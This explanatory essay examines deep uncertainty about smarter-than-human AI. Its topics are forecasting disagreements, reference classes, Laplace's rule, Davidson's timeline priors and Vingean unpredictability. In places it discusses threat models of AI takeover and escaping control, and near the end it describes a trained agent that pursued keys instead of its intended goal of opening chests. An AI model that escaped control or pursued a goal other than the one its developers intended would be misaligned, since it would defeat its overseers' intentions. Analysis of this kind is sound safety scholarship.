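# Deep uncertainty about smarter-than-human AI, and how to decide under it

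## What is deep uncertainty, and why is smarter-than-human AI said to be a case of it?

Deep uncertainty is a policy analysis term for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Analysts use it for problems such as climate change and planning large infrastructure, where today's choices have effects that nobody can work out in advance. Some researchers now apply it to smarter-than-human artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists disagree about when it will arrive and what it would do, and governments and companies have to make decisions about it in the meantime.

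People use several terms for smarter-than-human AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Only the first definition depends on AI's effects on society, so either kind could exist without the other. Millions of cheap AI workers of ordinary skill might transform an economy, while a superintelligence that its developer kept switched off would not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something more modest, a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, though definitions vary widely.

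### Credence, expected value and Knight's distinction

People who reason carefully about an uncertain future often start with credences. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, based on how confident they are in it. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is 70% likely. People can then use their credences to calculate the expected value of an action. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

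Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for $1 million. A serious flood would do $20 million of damage without the barrier and none with it. If the council's credence in such a flood is 0.1, the expected loss from not building is 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million, twice the price of the barrier, so the council should build. At a credence of 0.02, the expected loss is only $400,000, so the council should not build. The break-even credence is 0.05.

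The calculation needs a model of how the barrier affects the water, a probability for the flood and a price for the damage. A council with a century of river records and a competent engineer can plausibly supply all three, but the calculation is hard to use when any of them is missing.

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation (as with dice) or from past statistics (as with house fires). He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too close to unique. An insurer with ten thousand houses faces risk, because any one house may burn but total losses are steady enough to price. Someone starting the first business of its kind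 has no similar businesses to estimate the odds from, so they have to rely on judgement.

Knight thought that people still estimate odds when they have no statistics. They put an opinion into the form "a successes in b trials" and treat it much like any other probability. For a single isolated case, he argued, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. But he added that a sensible person rarely treats a case as wholly isolated, because there will be other bets, and good and bad luck partly cancel over a lifetime. He made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life. That exception matters for AI because some feared outcomes would leave nobody to make later bets.

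Decision analysts still disagree about whether a probability assigned to a one-off event means anything. *Deep Uncertainty*, a text on expert judgement, reports that many think subjective probability plus careful sensitivity analysis is enough, while others follow Knight and hold that some situations cannot be assigned probabilities at all.

### From uncertainty to deep uncertainty

Knight's distinction is about probabilities, but policy analysts found that they often had worse problems. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel quote a 1989 remark by the analyst E. S. Quade that random variation is "among the least of our worries", because ignorance about the state of the world and human behaviour matters far more. They count uncertainty about a model's structure among the most important kinds of uncertainty and the hardest to handle.

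The usual definition of deep uncertainty goes back to work by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes in 2003. In the version that the research organisation RAND gives in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on one or more of three things: the conceptual models that relate the driving forces in a system, the probability distributions for its key variables, and how to weigh the outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, a journal paper on planning, lists the same elements and adds the boundaries of the system, meaning what the analyst includes in the problem.

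The flood barrier example illustrates each element. The council may not know whether the barrier will hold the water back or push it onto the next village, which is a gap in its model. It may distrust its century of records because the climate is changing, which leaves it without a probability of a flood. Its members may also disagree about whether an old church is worth more than forty acres of farmland, and more measurements of the river won't settle that disagreement.

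Because this definition includes the phrase "or cannot agree", a group can be in deep uncertainty even if none of its members feels uncertain. A council whose engineers have split into two confident camps is one example. The definition also joins its elements with "or", so a disagreement about values alone is enough to qualify, which would include most of politics. Calling AI a case of deep uncertainty is therefore not very informative until one has said which elements are unknown or disputed, and by whom.

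### Four unknowns about advanced AI

People do not know when smarter-than-human systems will arrive, what they will be able to do, what they will actually do, or which human actions would improve the result. These are separate questions, but people often conflate them in public debate.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the forecasting literature, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that "when" can mean at least three dates: when a system with the ability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when people use it in ordinary products, and when its effects on jobs or security become measurable. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded.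 In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap may be real, because automating all labour also requires employers to adopt the machines, but the gap is very large for two such closely related questions.

Even when people agree on definitions, they still disagree substantially. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk. The disagreement is clearest over what the systems will be able to do. All sides accept that the performance of AI models has improved regularly as developers increased computing power and data over several orders of magnitude. Some researchers see no principled reason for this pattern to fail and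 think that current designs, made large enough, will reach general intelligence. Others, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think that these designs lack something essential, such as an internal model of how the world works, and that making them larger will not supply it. Past results can't show which camp is right, because both accept those results and disagree about whether continuing the trend will lead to general intelligence.

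Experts' forecasts can vary widely even when the question is precise. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. The question was worded clearly enough that a vague definition is unlikely to explain the disagreement, yet a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 percent or more and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or less.

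What AI systems will do is a separate question from what they can do. A system might perform most paid work and still have no tendency to form and pursue its own goals, the trait that most worries people concerned with safety. Here too, disagreement persists after discussion. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and generalist forecasters with strong records on short-term questions still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of exchanging arguments and evidence. Risk estimates depend on how people are expected to respond to AI as well as on how the systems are expected to behave, so this result doesn't isolate disagreement about the systems' behaviour.

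The question of which actions would help gets the least attention of the four, though it is arguably the one a decision-maker most needs answered. As Sarma and colleagues put it, an official who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Even people who accept the same forecast may choose differently, because a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently.

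Smarter-than-human AI therefore meets every part of the definition, since people dispute the model (whether scale will suffice and what a policy would change), the probabilities, and the values. They are not totally ignorant, though. Sarma and colleagues themselves think that trends in computing power and investment are useful for prediction. But those trends measure the inputs to AI, and the hard questions are about what those inputs will produce.

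### What Good and Vinge said could not be foreseen

The idea that smarter machines would have unknown consequences is much older than present systems. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The British statistician I. J. Good left the outcome open. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion", and wrote that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

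The better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, dated by many writers to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and that it would "transform society in an unimaginable way".

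Good called the society that would follow the machine unimaginable, but he had a definite view of the mechanism and gave a date, which turned out to be wrong. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the stronger claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that when greater-than-human intelligence arrives, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers, whose work involves extrapolating, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or a day after the event, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.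 He was willing to reason about a mind like a person's running very fast, but he found a mind of a different quality hard to describe at all. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He also doubted that ideas of good and evil would fit the new era.

Vinge's essay covers the modern definition of deep uncertainty surprisingly well. Models fail, analogy replaces probability, and the scale of values no longer holds. But he placed his opaque wall after the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, and he felt free to forecast nearly everything before it. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that competition made it impossible to prevent if it was possible at all, and that attempts to confine a smarter-than-human machine would fail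 in practice. He allowed that it might never happen, in which case he expected progress in hardware to level off.

The claim that smarter-than-human AI makes the future unknowable in principle has little support. It rests on an analogy, that people stand to such AI roughly as animals stand to people. A reader can reject that analogy and still accept that AI is a case of deep uncertainty, because the policy analysts' definition requires only that the parties don't know or can't agree, not that the future be unknowable.

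### Why there is no single line to cross

Machines surpass people at different abilities at different times, although Good and Vinge both wrote as though a machine would at some point surpass people at everything. Good himself noted that the machines of his day were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. By 1993, as Vinge mentioned in passing, chess programs could already beat almost everyone.

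*Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online discussion notes, points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than people at many of them. Its stronger skills will have kept improving while its weakest one caught up. The looser alternative is to call a machine human-level when it can compete with a person overall, but this is hard to define usefully. For example, a test of whether a company would pay more for the machine than for a worker might count a microscope as human-level.

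Researchers have tried to do better, but they use different yardsticks. Among the definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect, one compares AI with a typical worker in most professions, another with the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and a third with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who proposed the ten-area measure in October 2025, scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 at 57 percent. The totals don't show how uneven performance was across the areas, with critical deficits in basic ones such as long-term memory.

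Other tests from the same period give a different impression. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the best score rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent for several models by 2024, against roughly 90 percent for human experts. No single person is an expert in all of those subjects, so the models had arguably already passed any individual in breadth of examinable knowledge. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. Newer models have since passed that mark. But it isn't obvious whether a system is above or below "human-level" if it arguably knows more than any one person, yet lacks a working long-term memory and fails about half of its five-hour tasks.

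The choice of measure also affects decisions. Sarma and colleagues warn that systems well short of general intelligence could still pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion, and several leading AI companies have written safety rules that take effect when a system shows a specific dangerous ability, whatever its general level. A government that waited for machines to exceed human intelligence before acting would first have to choose one of these measures, and under some of them a system might gain the ability the government feared years before any system counted as smarter than humans.

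## Can history supply a base rate for smarter-than-human AI?

A base rate is how often something has happened in a class of past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. If 3 of the last 60 rockets of some type exploded, the base rate of explosion is 5 percent, and someone who knows nothing about engines can use that figure as a sensible first guess for the next launch. There are no past cases of superintelligence, so any base rate for it has to come from a wider class of events that resemble it, and people disagree about which events do.

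### Why forecasters start from base rates

Most of the evidence that base rates help comes from forecasting tournaments. Between 2010 and 2020 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, asked thousands of people to put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical question, which asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster reasoned about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The first took what psychologists call the inside view, reasoning from the particulars of the case, and the second took the outside view, reasoning from a class of similar cases.

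Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written reasons, and found that the more accurate forecasters used them more. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. Comparison classes were only one of ten items in that course. But according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, among trained forecasters, reported use of comparison classes correlated with better accuracy, while reported use of some other items, such as post-mortems, correlated with worse. The correlation for comparison classes may only reflect that good forecasters like statistics.

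Detailed stories also deserve distrust because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but gives it another way to be wrong. A story with five steps, each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, comes true only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A base rate avoids this problem because it is calculated from every past case in which the outcome occurred, however it came about.

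The tournament questions were very different from questions about superintelligence, though. They covered periods of several weeks to about a year, and in one recent tournament 70 percent of them were about politics and international relations, which usually have precedents. Karvetski and colleagues also grant that insight into an unusual decision-maker will sometimes predict better than a crude reference class that groups dissimilar cases.

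### One event, many classes

Any event belongs to many classes, and their base rates differ. A forty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers, marathon runners and forty-year-olds, each with its own death rate. An insurer can narrow the class to forty-year-old marathon runners who smoke, but then it has fewer cases to count. If it keeps adding details, the class ends up containing only the person being insured, with no past deaths from which to estimate a rate.

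Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. But Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of it as well, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster can't escape the problem by calling a probability a personal opinion.

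In everyday forecasting, the problem of choosing a reference class is often manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the prospect of Greece leaving the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, all of which have happened many times. If the rates in these classes are close, the choice between them doesn't matter much.

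### A hundred inventions and a dozen hominids

The base rate for AI wiping out humanity depends heavily on which past events count as similar. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of such a technology and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander imagines someone arguing that the base rate is about 0 percent, because there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed humanity. He then offers a rival class with a base rate of about 100 percent. About a dozen times, he claims, a sapient species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. Alexander doesn't endorse either number. Writers on the forum LessWrong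 call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and his point is that a base rate needs an argument behind it like any other estimate.

We can quantify the clash with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that it occurs in the next trial. This is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, so a short run of identical results never produces certainty. For the inventions, the rule gives (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1 percent. For the hominids, taking a dozen as exactly twelve, it gives (12 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 93 percent.

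Someone who thinks both classes are relevant can take a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on successor species | Weight on inventions | Resulting probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% |

Giving the hominids a weight of even one in a hundred nearly doubles the estimate. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the weight, which neither historical record provides.

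The records are also less reliable than they look. The 1 percent figure for inventions depends on how many inventions count as major. Counting only ten gives 8 percent and counting a thousand gives 0.1 percent, even when people agree about everything that happened.

The hominid claim is even weaker as historical evidence. Alexander gives no source for it and uses it to make a debating point. No hominid designed its successor. A species can disappear because its whole population gradually evolved into the later one, a change in climate killed it, or its successor outcompeted or killed it. Only the last of these resembles what people fear from AI. Even where two species met, replacement could be incomplete; for example, many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA. The list also traces the family tree back from the sole survivor, so it leaves out any smarter branch that died out while less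 intelligent relatives survived.

Still, correcting the fossil history would change the combined estimate less than changing the weight could. If only six of the twelve cases were real displacements, Laplace's rule would give 7/14, or 50 percent, and with a weight of 0.1 the combined estimate would fall from about 10 percent to about 6. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on the original figures multiplies the estimate by more than four.

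### What would make one class better than another

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging a base rate's accuracy by how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the past ones. For coin tosses, the two are practically identical. For car accidents, they say, estimates might differ by about 20 percent depending on which past drivers an insurer uses, which is accurate enough to run an insurance company. The resemblance is weaker for political events and, in their view, much weaker still for extinction from AI.

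The test is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the inventions or the hominids are the better reference class. AI resembles the inventions in that people design it, sell it and have reasons to make it do what they want. It would resemble the hominids if it acted for ends of its own and competed with people for what it needed. So choosing a class requires knowing roughly what smarter-than-human systems will do, which is what the class was supposed to help predict. Whether someone finds the inventions the natural comparison will depend on whether they already expect AI to remain a tool or become a rival.

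In later work, the same two authors place AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread because firms and institutions adapt slowly. This is a better argument than counting inventions because it identifies a mechanism that could also apply to AI. But it bears mainly on how quickly AI will change society, and it gives no extinction rate. In their 2024 essay, they write that past breakthroughs can offer qualitative insights but cannot justify a number. A critic could also reply that sufficiently capable AI might do much of the adapting itself, so slow human institutions would delay its spread less.

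A good safety record can also mislead when people can change the conditions behind it. In *Don't Worry*, the futurist Anders Sandberg discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that reassured readers about nuclear chain reactions. French physicists had split uranium atoms under water and found that the reaction died out because the neutrons it released moved too fast to split many more. The article reported that most scientists thought this result very likely held in general. Engineers later designed around it by slowing the neutrons in reactors and, in bombs, by using isotopes that fast neutrons can split.

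Sandberg concludes that evidence of safety under known conditions carries over to new ones only if nobody can change the conditions, the result extrapolates smoothly, or the danger depends on the thing shown to be impossible. The record of inventions does poorly on these tests because AI developers are trying to change the relevant condition by building systems that can do more of what people do. The hominid record does little better, because natural selection and engineering produce intelligence in very different ways.

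### What survivors cannot observe

The record of inventions is doubtful for another reason. If any of the hundred had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count them, so anyone who looks back will find no human extinction in the record.

If each major invention had carried a 5 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Survival would normally be strong evidence against a 5 percent rate. But anyone alive to check the record will find that humanity survived, whether the true rate was 5 percent or one in a million, so on this argument the record can't help us distinguish between the two rates.

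Not everyone accepts this. In an example associated with the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, people who find that humanity has survived a hundred inventions should think it more likely that inventions are fairly safe. Philosophers still disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence or take it as given.

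Evidence about smaller disasters partly avoids the problem. No invention has killed half of humanity, and if one had, the survivors would have recorded it. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. This works because the same physics governs rocks of every size. It would also work for AI if catastrophic failures were larger versions of common ones, but minor accidents are weaker evidence if the worst failures appear only in systems capable enough to escape control.

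One commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applied observation selection to the timing of AI as well. The commenter argued that more people take an interest in the question as AI gets closer, so a randomly chosen member of that group should expect to be near the end. If the group grows exponentially, its middle member lives just one doubling time before AI arrives. This argument treats the reader as a random draw from people interested in AI timing, and a different reference class would give a different date.

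### Estimating the odds of something that has never happened

The most careful attempt to use reference classes here is about when AGI will arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. He calls the answer a prior, meaning a probability held before considering more specific evidence, such as how good current systems are.

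An obvious starting point is Laplace's rule, which treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI explains in *Grokking semi-informative priors*. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 0.8. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20 percent.

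Before any trials have taken place, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance that the first will succeed. If each year of research counts as a trial, the rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson thinks this is much too high. The results also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The ten-year figure drops to 83 percent if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99 percent if it lasts a month.

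He therefore lets the user choose the starting point. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). The number v, which he calls virtual successes, controls how fast failures lower the estimate, and he usually sets it at 1. With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule again. With N = 300, his preferred value, 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 1 − 363/379, or about 4 percent.

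So the first-trial probability matters more than anything else, and Davidson uses four reference classes to pin it down:

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first year's chance | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | most |
| Ambitious technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | weakly |
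| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. For transformative technologies, he assumes only two past cases and concedes that there may be none of comparable impact. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

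The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial and when the trials begin. If a trial is a given percentage increase in researchers' work or in computing power, instead of a calendar year, the estimate rises from 4 percent to 8 or 15 percent, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly. A sceptic might start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. This adds thousands of failures and, if every year counts equally, cuts the 4 percent to about 0.2 percent. If ancient years count for less because fewer people were alive or technology moved more slowly, the figure rises to about 3 percent. Davidson averages several versions of the model, using weights he says he set by intuition, and arrives at 8 percent by 2036. Plausible inputs give anything from 1 to 18 percent.

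A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of Epoch AI's explanation, objected that a clear-cut "first trial" makes no sense for AGI, let alone a probability for it. The history of AI research does look more like a long accumulation of partial results than like 64 separate attempts. Davidson defends the trials as a convenience. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and their results after a few decades were within a factor of two of each other. This comparison addresses the objection to trials better than it addresses doubts about where the starting number comes from.

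His forecast is now mostly of historical interest, since it deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become. The method's more lasting lesson is that the failures up to 2020 could not, on their own, justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 percent. Anyone who went that low had to believe, before the research started, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

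The same formula shows that the 1 percent estimate for inventions is flawed because it depends heavily on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule assumes that the first major invention was as likely as not to end humanity, and a hundred safe inventions lower that probability from 1/2 to 1/102. Someone who started at 1 in 10,000 would end at 1 in 10,100, so the same hundred inventions would barely change their estimate.

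### Do extinction probabilities have any support at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability of extinction from AI. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, but they think a government owes a justification to people who are burdened by restrictions on AI and may reasonably disagree with them. They identify three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and argue that none of them works for extinction from AI.

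Induction from past cases fails because there is no suitable reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but two authors argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Deduction from a theory works for asteroids, because physics links the size of a rock to the damage it does. Theories of AI are much less developed. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but that assumption is shaky and doesn't address loss of control. Even a good theory might be mistaken. Sandberg says that when he and his co-authors studied the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, they found that for very unlikely disasters the chance of an error in the analysis outweighs the risk itself.

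That leaves subjective judgement, and the judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The generalist forecasters' median was 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say both groups' estimates may be too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting.

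Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters exaggerate the risk of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never reports less than 1 percent. If the two answered different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, to reliably show which was better.

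This argument is weaker than it looks, because the two forecasters differ on only about one question in a hundred, so nearly all of those hundred million forecasts are irrelevant to the comparison. A test made up entirely of rare events would be far quicker. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance and none of them happens, the forecasts are already suspect, since correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But skill at predicting 300 rare earthquakes and bankruptcies may not carry over to AI. The case against track records therefore rests mostly on the reference class problem rather than on the arithmetic of scoring.

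In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who disclosed working at the forecasting website Metaculus, answered that probabilities for unique events can still be useful for policy. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, two of the reasons are that people who state probabilities can be held to account for their forecasts of AI progress, and that the numbers complement other tools such as scenario planning. This argument doesn't show that anyone's extinction estimate is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it, since they favour forecasting AI milestones, where the outcomes are known soon enough to check the forecasts.

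Alexander's more basic reply is that people who can't prove something either way still have to make a best guess. His own guess was a 33 percent chance of extinction. He adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 percent, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. But this rule has a version of Hájek's problem. It gives extinction 50 percent if the question is whether AI will cause it, but a third if the question has three possible answers (extinction, survival with great harm, survival without it) and the person is equally ignorant about each. Alexander himself mocks the idea that listing a hundred possible outcomes makes each one 1 percent likely, yet his 50 percent depends in much the same way on how one divides up the possibilities.

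A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that the risk from AI can't be estimated separately from efforts to reduce it, which is a problem for high and low estimates alike. Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and then ask how much a deflection programme would help. They can't do this for AI, because people build it, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A probability of extinction from AI therefore includes a guess about how much safety work people will do, which forecasters rarely state.

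Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can estimate the risk from AI reliably, yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They want policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Another reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a view about political legitimacy, and someone could reject it while agreeing with everything they say about forecasts.

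## What can be known about a system smarter than its observer?

When past cases supply no base rate, people can still try to predict a system from its design and purpose. But the people predicting smarter-than-human AI would be less capable than the system. Vinge met this problem as a novelist, because an author who calls a character a genius still has to think of what the character does. He once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

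### Why nobody can predict every move of a better player

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers. If one of them could have predicted its move in any position, he could have played those moves himself and been as good as Deep Blue. None of the programmers could play that well, so none of them could have predicted all its moves.

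*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. This condition excludes games such as noughts and crosses, where anyone who knows the strategy can play perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw against them.

One reader of the entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, so the rule can only cover predictions made without a machine's help and in useful time. If a program examines 100 million positions a second and a person examines one, the person needs about three years to reproduce one second of the program's search.

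The argument shows only that an observer can't predict every move, and many moves may still be easy to predict. For example, a beginner can predict the next move when a player in check has only one legal reply. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. He argues that if a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He grants that people might still predict its behaviour better than chance, and the subtitle of the published version limits the claim to predicting "all actions". An observer could predict nine decisions out of ten without contradicting the proof, though the tenth might be the most important.

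### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they could be fairly confident that it would beat them at chess. Writers on AI safety use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this situation, in which an observer cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but can be fairly confident of the result.

Chess players can put numbers on the second half. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

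E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points this is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 99 |

As the gap grows, the weaker player finds the stronger one's moves harder to predict and the result easier.

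An observer can sometimes predict the result of a smarter system's moves without being able to predict the moves themselves, even though the moves produce the result. A chess spectator who has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will choose might give each a probability of 5 percent. She would make the same forecast for a machine that picks one of the 20 at random, yet she should expect Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. She should also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue plays a move that looks terrible, she has probably missed something, but if the random machine plays it, the move is probably terrible.

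An observer's confidence in Deep Blue comes from knowing that its programmers built it to win, and from its record. The analogy is weaker for a superintelligence, which has no record. A player has no meaningful Elo rating before playing rated opponents, and no superintelligence has played a game, run a company or fought a war. Without a record, the observer has to rely on the plausible general idea that more intelligence brings more success. But success also depends on the starting position. For example, a grandmaster who starts without a queen may well lose to a good amateur.

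### Where the chess analogy fails

The rules of chess define winning, and everyone knows that a chess program aims to win. A superintelligence might have a very different goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence's final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi. If observers don't know the goal, they can infer almost nothing about what will happen from being 99 percent sure that the system will achieve it.

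The developers of a system may not know what goal it has learned. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Someone who predicted that the agent would competently open chests there would have been wrong, even though it was competent at collecting keys.

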